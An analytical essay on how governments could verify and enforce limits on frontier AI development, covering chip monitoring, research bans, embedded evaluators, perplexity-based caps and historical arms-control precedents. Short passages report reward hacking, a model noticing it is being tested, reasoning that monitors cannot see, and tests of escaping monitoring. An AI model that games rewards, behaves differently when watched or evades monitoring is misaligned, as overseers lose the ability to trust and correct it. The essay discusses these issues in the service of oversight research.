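Inspectors could test a developer's declaration about a training run by repeating part of the run. Developers save copies of a model as training proceeds. Inspectors could start from one saved copy, run the declared code on the declared data, and see whether they got the next copy. They would need access to the developer's most valuable secrets, so they would have to work in a small data centre that both governments had secured and that released only the result. The governments would first have to build such a centre and convince each other that it was secure.

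Security features inside chips could make the check more thorough. With secure boot, a chip starts only if it has approved system software, which could keep a record of what the chip does. With confidential computing, two parties encrypt their data so that only a program they have both examined can use it, and the hardware signs the result. A government could then test a rival's model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions. Nvidia, Huawei and other chip designers have built or announced versions of these features. The UK AI Security Institute has used some in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined.

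Stopping a government from cheating on a treaty is much harder than protecting a company's data from an ordinary criminal. Baker and colleagues expect that capable attackers could break the security features of today's chips. Each government would also have to trust chips that a rival's companies might have designed or made, and owners might have to replace their existing chips.

Separate devices beside the chips would avoid part of this problem because engineers from both countries could examine them together. A network tap would copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Power meters and other sensors would estimate the total work a cluster had done. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use and similar measurements would be enough to identify training if a government tried to disguise it. They are more hopeful about a secure processor next to each chip that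 could save samples of the chip's memory. In 2024 they thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Barnett wrote in 2026 that chip monitoring still had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

A simpler approach is to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. During training, chips must exchange corrections to the model's weights, which can amount to terabytes, whereas a long written answer takes only a few kilobytes. Each group could therefore answer customers' questions but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors would need to enter the building and monitor the connections but would not need to see any code. This would suit a pause that lets companies keep selling their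 existing models.

If governments trust none of these methods, Barnett proposes, as a last resort, that they switch chips off or physically disconnect them and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. They could do this now, and it would reveal almost nothing about anyone's models, but nobody could use the chips for medicine, business or any other permitted purpose.

| Method | What it would detect | What it could expose | State of development |
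|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating parts of declared work | False accounts of training | Model, data and code, unless a trusted centre protects them | Proposed; technical problems remain |
| Security features in chips | Nearly any unapproved use | Little if they are secure, a great deal if not | Basic versions exist, but governments could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Work that differs from the declaration | Data passing between chips | Proposed; some versions could fit existing chips |
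| Power meters and other sensors | Large amounts of undeclared work | The site's level of activity | Meters exist; reliable analysis does not |
| Slow connections between groups | Changes to the connections; the limit itself prevents large runs | Layout of the site | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
| Powering chips down | Any use of the chips | Number and location of chips | Available now |

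Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement even if they needed to do so very soon. Most of the methods in their report require years of research, but letting foreign inspectors examine data centres can often replace the missing technology. How soon an agreement is possible therefore depends partly on politics, because a government that insists on keeping its secrets must wait for better devices.

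Combining methods would make violations harder to hide. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each had only a 30% chance of exposing a particular violation, and the layers failed independently, there would be about an 88% chance that at least one would expose it. The real chance could be lower, because a government able to deceive one layer might be good at deceiving others. Even a partial set would be useful, since the approach doesn't require any single method to be perfect.

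Inspectors will find some discrepancies that have innocent causes, such as a broken meter. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond in stages, first asking for an explanation, then investigating, then demanding closer monitoring, and finally requiring a temporary shutdown of the cluster. Without these stages, governments would have to choose between ignoring a warning and accusing a rival of cheating.

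### Research

Limits on research are harder to verify because much of it needs few chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a finding by Barnett that developers worked out about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s unregistered. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight in the world.

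However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to test an idea at scale to know whether it will improve a frontier model. Large tests are more likely to attract attention. If inspectors reviewed the code for every training run on registered chips, they could notice an undeclared method. They might not find out who invented it, but they could prevent anyone from using it on the largest clusters. The review would expose valuable code, so Scher suggests that software do most of the reviewing and refer only suspicious cases to people.

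Scher lists 28 measures. Some apply to secret projects and others to companies that openly do related work. Such companies could register their research plans in advance, keep records for inspectors, and host full-time auditors, as American nuclear power plants have done since 1978. AI could review their code and experiment logs for signs of forbidden research, but someone would have to make sure that the AI was competent, that nobody could trick it, and that it saw everything it was supposed to see.

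Inspectors could interview researchers separately about their recent work and look for contradictions. This needs no new technology, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to conduct interviews. Inspectors would learn some trade secrets, and Scher suggests that a researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent abuse. It is unclear whether interviews would work, since that depends on how well people lie. Scher proposes research into lie detection, but scientists have not shown that polygraphs are reliable for screening, and a false accusation under an AI treaty could ruin someone's life.

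Whistleblowers may be more useful, because one person who objects to a secret project can reveal it. The more people a project needed, the harder it would be to keep secret. An American programme pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher would offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families.

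Automation could reduce the number of people a secret project needs. Suppose that each member independently has a 0.1% chance of reporting the project in a given year. With 1,000 members, the chance that at least one reports it is about 63%. If AI allows 50 people to do the same work, the chance falls to about 5%. Interviews also become less useful, because there are fewer people to question and fewer contradictions to find. Once AI can do all the research, a secret project needs only a capable model and chips to run it on. Secret data centres, which Scher considers the hardest part of the problem, would matter most at that point.

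Automation also helps inspectors, because reading every instruction a company gives its AI systems, and everything those systems write, is much less objectionable than reading every employee's messages. Many companies already use software to detect forbidden requests to their models, and Scher thinks they could easily add AI research to the requests it detects. Proving to a foreign government that the software covers every model on every relevant chip would be much harder.

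Governments could try to stop developers from making AI capable of this research. One of Scher's examples is a rule that limits code to 5% of a model's training data and caps the model's score on tests of AI research skill. But nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do, and models were already writing most of a leading company's code before any such rule existed.

A ban would probably discourage a lot of research even where inspectors could not see it, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would avoid an illegal business. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the estimate speculative. Scher also warns that governments could use measures for checking compliance to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. The risk is small with whistleblowers and much greater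 with employee-monitoring software and secret searches.

### Evaluators inside the companies

So far, AI companies themselves have set up the closest thing to an inspectorate. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators*. The company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

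These evaluators can see things that no satellite or power meter could, including a company's unreleased models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements that evaluators could monitor: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

The division of compute is also where Anthropic limited METR's assessment of its research. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that METR's public report also had to leave out Anthropic's own judgement of its progress on fundamental algorithms. A rival government would particularly want to know both. Anthropic had an understandable reason to protect a commercial secret, but a treaty inspector could not accept such a restriction without some other way to check.

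Compute figures are also of little use until everyone agrees on what counts as work on capabilities. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) describes counting everything an AI company does as the simplest solution. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition that allows for safety research and some product work, but they would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. They would also ignore activities that use very little compute. This makes the rule easier to apply, but it could exempt important research, given the finding that half of the methods behind two leading models came from small experiments. A limit on total compute would restrict later tests of such methods more than their discovery.

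Embedded evaluators offer good evidence about the companies that invite them, and they may build the skills a future inspectorate would need. They cannot assess a company or government that does not let them in. China is also unlikely to accept the findings of an American nonprofit whose reports an American company can redact. Treaty inspectors would need a legal right of access, and the American and Chinese governments would both have to approve them.

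### Perplexity as a common measure

Companies that agree on a capability cap need a way to measure capability. On 22 November 2026 Pachocki proposed using perplexity. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick, describes perplexity as a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss for that step is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss over the whole text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have an average loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

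OpenAI measures loss on some of its own computer code, which it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. By November, an unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732. In natural logarithms, that is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1, which looks small compared with the difference in what the two models can do.

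Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would promise not to push a model's loss below a certain level until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a specific milestone. Loss combines a wide range of abilities in one number and, unlike an ordinary test, does not run out of difficult questions. It also includes gains from better methods, which a limit on compute misses. Developers can measure it after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards good results, so a company could stop before it had a finished model.

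There may be little time to agree on a limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined 13 OpenAI models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. The Rupture Brief reports that Pachocki places the next range of capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. If loss kept falling at the recent rate, a successor to the November model would enter that range in under three months. This estimate extrapolates from less than a year of data, and OpenAI admits that it has only a small amount of test text (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

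Figures from different companies are also hard to compare, because some texts are easier to predict than others and companies divide text into tokens in different ways. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports Anthropic's own losses, which run from 0.313 for its first Claude model to 0.225 for its best internal one. They look far lower than OpenAI's, but Anthropic measures them on its own code, so the difference does not show that its models are better. An outside body could test every company's models on the same secret text and average the loss over characters instead of tokens. That would improve the comparison if the companies gave the body access to their unfinished models and the text stayed out of their training data.

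Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit. The most convincing is that it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article, gives the figures, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

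| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical losses, though their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Kaplan's second objection is that a measure can become unreliable once companies have a reason to influence it. Customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss, so a company could let its figure look worse without losing business. It would be harder for the company to look weaker on tests of the finished product, because it would have to sell a worse model or lie about the results, and an outside evaluator might catch the lie.

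Third, Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. A mistake in how training rewards a model can teach it to pursue a high score by bad means, and more training strengthens the effect. As evidence that better pretraining is safer, Kaplan compares four recent Claude models that went through later training together. The score for misaligned behaviour in an automated audit fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

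This evidence is thin, as Kaplan partly admits. It covers only four models, the differences are modest, and Fable 5.2 was the most likely to notice that it was being tested. OpenAI also has a reason to worry about stronger pretraining, because it finds that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less reasoning for people to monitor. Kaplan answers that the AI systems that monitor other models will improve too. Neither company has shown which danger is greater.

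The two proposals are closer than the argument suggests because, in Kaplan's summary, Pachocki would base the limits on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can escape monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research. Embedded evaluators would check the results. An agreement with several measures would be harder to satisfy by accident or by design, but the parties would need to decide in advance what to do when the measures give conflicting results. All of the measures apply only to models that inspectors know about, so they could supplement the search for chips but not replace it.

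### Why checking gets harder

Barnett describes fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how difficult each would be to reverse. Political obstacles, such as a refusal to accept inspectors, are among the easiest to reverse, since a frightened government can change its mind quickly. Improvements in AI methods are among the hardest, because nobody can make researchers around the world forget them. Creating a dangerous model is similarly hard to undo, because nobody can confirm that every copy has been deleted.

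As training methods improve, developers will eventually be able to train dangerous models on clusters that nobody has to register. The draft treaty sets the limit for an unregistered cluster at 16 chips. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take 16 in about eight years. At the fastest, this would happen in just over two years. Inspectors could lower the limit, but they would then have to search many more buildings and eventually people's homes. The wide range of estimates makes it hard to plan an inspection system, which might last most of a decade or be nearly useless by 2029.

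Anthropic's figures suggest that compute limits are already becoming somewhat less effective. Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ operations as their threshold for a frontier model. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took fewer operations than that to train, often far fewer. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ in a single training run. Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵, which would help for a time.

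Still, Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers use so much of it for experiments, producing training data and reinforcement learning. These uses make a limit on individual training runs less useful than it was, but they strengthen the case for tracking a company's total stock of chips.

Most chips are still in large data centres, but Barnett notes that their number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Developers can also increasingly spread training across several sites. As more countries acquire the means to build advanced AI, countries beyond the United States, China and their allies will need to sign an agreement.

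Barnett's strongest argument against waiting is that no one knows where the point of no return is. Governments cannot tell how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. They may recognise the threshold only after they have passed it. Barnett therefore recommends taking the less demanding steps now. Governments could record where chips are, encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it, keep chip production concentrated, and pay for research on monitoring. They could also tell each other where their main data centres are and what their best models can do. None of this would slow AI development, so a government could do it without first deciding whether to support a pause.

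One benefit of waiting is that monitoring devices could improve. An agreement made in 2028 might be able to use tested network taps and secure chips that did not exist in 2026. But engineers will develop those devices only if someone funds the work, whereas AI companies already fund better training methods because they compete with each other.

Baker and colleagues do not think that inspectors could indefinitely prevent any particular capability from spreading. They think verification should cover the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Governments that needed more time could limit chip production and perhaps the largest experiments, which would slow the decline in what inspectors can see.

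## What treaties and export controls show about enforcement

Inspectors can report a violation, but a government still has to act. No country has yet tried to enforce limits on frontier AI development against a rival, so the available evidence comes from treaties on weapons and pollution and from American controls on AI chip exports.

### Why rivals rarely let inspectors in

Weapons are expensive, and two rivals that both arm may end up no safer than if neither had, yet governments seldom agree to stop. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is because inspections that expose cheating can also reveal information useful in a war. Coe and Vaynman consider fear of cheating an incomplete explanation, because a government could let inspectors go anywhere at any time and would then be unable to hide cheating. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but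 not so much that the inspecting country would rather attack, or build more weapons itself, than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

In their model, one country can arm and the other can watch it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that avoiding an arms race saves the two countries 10 in total, and that the watching country offers all of this as a reward for compliance. A new weapon would be worth 50 more to the arming country than its position after being caught. Each month of trying to build one costs 1 and has a 10% chance of success, so a month of cheating is worth 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. The arming country loses the reward of 10 if it succeeds, because the weapon then becomes known, or if it fails and the watching country notices. Complying is the better choice if the chance of losing the reward is at least 40%, so the watching country must notice at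 least a third of failed attempts. If the chance of success were 20% a month, cheating would be worth 9 and the watching country would have to notice 88% of failed attempts. Inspections therefore have to be more intrusive when a country can build a weapon faster.

How much monitoring an agreement needs also depends on what it limits. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter most when nobody else has any. For the same reason, an agreement on superintelligence would need especially close monitoring if secretly building one system would be decisive.

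Between the two world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, where spies could count it. They never agreed to limit armies or aircraft. A factory that made civilian planes could soon make bombers, so only intrusive inspections would have worked. Britain refused them for fear of revealing how little war material it had. An AI agreement would face both situations. A data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide, as a battleship was. AI research is more like the aircraft industry, because the same people and computers can do permitted and forbidden work.

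Coe and Vaynman mention that states could get around this by banning the civilian version too. If the great powers had banned all motor vehicles, violations would have been easy to see, but they would also have had to do without lorries. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues similarly forbids nearly all large training runs because inspectors cannot tell which ones are dangerous.

Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, such as opposition from legislators who distrust any treaty. Coe and Vaynman answer that these opponents are influential mainly because governments refuse the inspections that would satisfy them.

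### Whether treaties change what governments do

In 2022, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first attempt to combine all the quantitative research on the effects of treaties. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* Only 82 gave enough detail to combine their results, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

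Poirier and Hoffman found in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction. Outside trade and finance, the only design choice associated with better results was an enforcement mechanism, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties also seemed to achieve more when few countries negotiated them, and their effects were larger around the time of signing than years later.

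This supports building penalties into an AI agreement and starting with only the United States and China. But the researchers included only treaties between more than two countries, which leaves out the main nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow. Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that some treaties may appear to have failed because nobody has studied them well enough. It is also uncertain whether penalties make treaties work, since governments may accept them mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. The finding on transparency is weak evidence about inspections inside a data centre, because a transparency mechanism may only require governments to publish reports about themselves.

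Trade treaties worked whether or not they had a formal enforcement mechanism, likely in part because a country harmed by a violation can retaliate with tariffs and lift them once the other side complies. A country that discovers a secret AI project has no such mild, reversible response unless the agreement provides one.

### Nuclear limits between Washington and Moscow

An attempt to freeze the superpowers' nuclear arsenals failed in 1964. The two countries reached an agreement in 1972, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then could count missile silos without anyone's permission.

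Satellites also exposed a violation of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted where the United States and the Soviet Union could build large radars. In July 1983 an American satellite detected a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that had already been under construction for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The United States refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the Soviet Union took the radar down. Construction stopped in 1988, and a year later the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", was an open violation (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). American pressure succeeded because the Soviet Union wanted the new treaty, but workers did not begin to dismantle the radar until 1990, seven years after it was detected.

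The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. These were small and mobile, so satellites could not count them reliably. American negotiators first demanded inspections of any missile site at any time, then realised that they could not allow Soviet inspectors the same access. They later proposed close monitoring of a single factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals' secrecy mostly hid waste and incompetence. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Engineers hope to apply the same principle as the missile sensor to AI, with devices that check a chip's work without exposing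 the model.

Inspections under the INF treaty ended in 2001. According to the American account reported in The Moscow Times (2019), Russia began secretly developing a banned missile a few years later. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that the American government told Congress about the missile in 2011, raised it with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in 2014, but that Russia denied the accusation and deployed three battalions of the missile. The treaty ended in 2019.

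Critics of arms control argue that democracies are slow to accuse a country of cheating because they want to protect the treaty. The delay partly fits this argument, but American officials also did not know at first whether the missile was ground-launched, and the treaty banned only ground-launched missiles. Their main sanction was eventually to leave the treaty, which freed the United States to build such missiles but let Russia keep its own. The threat to restart AI development if a rival breaks a pause is a similar sanction.

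New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. In the first year, each side carried out 18 inspections, and together they exchanged 1,800 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Both met the limits by 2018. They suspended inspections during the pandemic, and Russia refused to restart them in 2022. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. The United States then withheld its own data, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*.

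Even without inspectors, American intelligence found no sign that Russia had greatly exceeded New START's limits. It judged that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In late September the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should already have begun (*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

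Inspections under New START ended because of a dispute over the war in Ukraine, not over nuclear weapons, and an AI agreement could break down in the same way over Taiwan. The United States and Russia still stayed close to the treaty's limits for three more years, probably in part because they had little to gain from cheating. A few dozen extra warheads hardly matter to a country that already has 1,550, but a secret lead in AI might matter a great deal. An AI agreement would therefore be less likely to survive three years without inspections.

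### A ban that nobody could check

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention prohibits the development and production of biological weapons but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined and then built the world's largest biological weapons programme. In *Biohazard*, Ken Alibek describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. He was a senior official of Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organisation that ran much of the programme.

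Western governments had suspicions but little proof until 1989, when another Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. The programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. No formal penalty followed. President Boris Yeltsin ordered the work to stop in 1992, but The Spectator (1993) reported signs nine months later that people in the programme were disobeying.

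Governments still have not agreed on how to verify compliance with the convention. In 2022 they put verification back on the agenda, ending a 21-year deadlock (CBW Events). A working group is due to report to a conference in 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*.

The ban on biological weapons is the closest precedent for a ban on AI research. In both fields, small teams can do dangerous work in ordinary buildings, and much of it looks like legitimate science. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed several thousand people, yet it lasted 17 years before a high-level defector exposed it. A secret AI project that used AI to do most of the research would need far fewer people. The large data centres used for training are much easier to find than a laboratory, so the precedent casts more doubt on enforcing limits on research than on enforcing limits on training.

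### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. Almost every country has joined. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many governments feared in the 1960s. North Korea is the only country that has joined the treaty and then left it. But three members had secret nuclear programmes, with very different outcomes.

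Iraq hid most of its programme until it lost the Gulf War in 1991, and some of its other weapons work until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. It had suspended all its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam did this to protect his life. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. Inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the office that had hidden the weapons and also ran his personal security. American officials took his refusals as evidence of weapons. The United States invaded in 2003, the harshest enforcement in any of these cases, although Iraq no longer had the weapons.

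A government may refuse to open a military data centre to inspectors for reasons unrelated to any secret training run. The usual proposed solution is a neutral inspectorate, but it works only if neither side can use it to spy on the other.

Inspections detected North Korea's cheating, but enforcement failed. In 1992 the agency's inspectors took samples showing that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. Under a 1994 deal, North Korea froze its reactor in return for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments knew that it was cheating, but a war to stop it would have exposed millions of people in Seoul to North Korean artillery.

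In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Under a deal in 2015, Iran accepted strict limits and close monitoring of its civilian nuclear sites. Coe and Vaynman explain that inspectors did not get the same access to military bases because their findings could have helped the United States choose targets. Inspectors reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran then far exceeded the limits, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. A country considering whether to open its data centres to a rival will remember that the rival can leave the agreement and keep what it has learned.

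The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly allows strong countries to restrain weaker ones, since it let the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons by 1967 keep them. It therefore provides little evidence about how the United States and China could restrain each other. It is a better guide to what might happen if the two agreed on limits on AI and then tried to impose them on everyone else.

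### The ozone treaty and the CFC-11 mystery

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful of these agreements. It has phased out 98% of the substances that damage the ozone layer, according to *Lessons for COP30*. Members may not trade in those substances with countries outside the treaty, so countries that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. Richer members also paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch to alternatives.

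The worst known violation involved CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. Production was supposed to end worldwide by 2010, but in 2018 scientists reported that emissions had been rising since about 2012. A campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency, then found Chinese foam factories still using the gas. In 2019 other scientists used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan and models of the wind to trace at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese government cracked down on the factories, and global emissions soon fell sharply.

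The violators were companies breaking Chinese law, and their government had little reason to protect them. An AI agreement could work equally well against a company that hides a training run from its own government, but it would be harder to enforce against a government's own project.

Two other advantages of the Montreal Protocol do not apply to AI. CFC-11 mixes into the air, so scientists can detect it from another country, while a training run leaves no such trace. Industry also had affordable substitutes for most uses of the banned chemicals. Specialised AI could replace some uses of a frontier model, but nothing else would give a government the power it might hope to get from superintelligence. The protocol's ban on trading the chemicals with non-members is easier to copy, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already includes a similar ban for AI chips.

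### Smuggled chips

American export controls are the closest current test of enforcement because they apply to the hardware that an AI agreement would limit. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, although the US government has changed the rules several times.

Smugglers evade export controls by selling through shell companies and resellers in other countries. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count successful smuggling directly, so the center relied on reported deals and other public evidence. If 140,000 H100s were in one place, they could train another Grok 4, but the smuggled chips probably went to many different buyers.

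Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chips being diverted. That December, prosecutors in Texas announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At about $31,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips, less than 4% of the think tank's median estimate for a single year. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro over a much larger scheme. They allege the group set up thousands of dummy servers in a warehouse to fool auditors while the real ones went to China. If that is true, treaty inspectors will need to test servers as well as count them.

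The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to confirm their location and would require sellers to report any that are diverted. American officials have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments, and Nvidia has built optional location software for its customers.

Smuggling would also make a later treaty harder to enforce. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may not appear in the purchase and supply records that investigators would use to find them. But export controls keep more of the world's compute in a few countries, and Scher and Thiergart note that this reduces the number of governments that would have to cooperate.

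Export controls are harder to enforce than a treaty in one respect, because the Chinese government benefits from the smuggling and has not promised to stop it. Under an agreement it would have to help, as it eventually did with CFC-11. But export controls don't need to be as strict to be useful. They achieve something even if they only slow China down, whereas a treaty could fail if a government collected a few tens of thousands of smuggled chips at one secret site.

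Enforcement also depends on whether the government still supports the rule. On the day the Texas case became public, President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, one of the chips the Houston company had smuggled.

### Whether AI is harder to limit than nuclear weapons

Slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War, according to an expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026). One good argument for this view is that a country saves money when it stops building warheads but gives up income when it stops building AI, since AI companies earn billions from their models and expect to earn more from better ones. A thief can also copy a model's weights in minutes, while stealing a bomb does not create a second one. Finally, the superpowers began to negotiate after the world had seen what a nuclear weapon did to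 Hiroshima, while experts still disagree about whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

Supporters of an agreement can reply that AI chips are easier to control than nuclear material. Many countries have uranium, but only a few factories can make the best AI chips. Plutonium remains usable for decades, while chips fail or become outdated within years, so a secret project would need new ones. Existing models could also continue to earn money during a pause. Lastly, a government has little reason to cheat if it expects to lose control of superintelligence, a fear that governments don't have about their own nuclear weapons.

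The argument that scarce chips make an agreement enforceable will weaken as training methods improve, because developers will need fewer chips to train a system of the same ability, whereas a bomb still needs about as much plutonium as it did decades ago.

Speed is the most serious difference. The dates in this table are approximate.

| Agreement | What others could check | Who cheated | How others found out | Years before discovery | What followed |
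|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Large sites, by satellite | Soviet Union | Satellite | 5 | Dismantling began 7 years later |
| INF Treaty | Missile sites, until 2001 | Russia, by the American account | American intelligence | 6 | The treaty ended 8 years later |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Almost nothing | Soviet Union | Defector | 17 | An order to stop, 3 years later |
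| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Declared nuclear material | Iraq | Defeat in war | 10 | Forced disarmament, sanctions, then invasion |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Declared nuclear material | North Korea | Inspectors' samples | 3 | Two failed deals and a nuclear test |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Declared nuclear material | Iran | Exiled opposition group | 17 | Sanctions, a deal, then bombing |
| Montreal Protocol | Gases in the air | Factories in China | Air measurements | 5 | Emissions fell within about a year |

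In Gan's model of an AI pause, by contrast, a country that starts cheating when the pause begins catches up with the paused leader in 12 months, and one that starts two years later does so in less than six. None of the violations in the table were discovered that quickly. The older treaties could survive long delays in detection because cheating on them rarely changed the balance of power within a year.

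The comparison may be too pessimistic, since inspectors would watch AI chips far more closely than anyone watched Soviet laboratories, and a project with few chips would advance more slowly than Gan assumes. These objections apply less to the delays after discovery. Governments spent most of that time arguing about the evidence and deciding what to do, and better sensors would shorten only the arguments about evidence. An AI agreement would have to settle in advance what evidence is enough to trigger a response and what that response would be.

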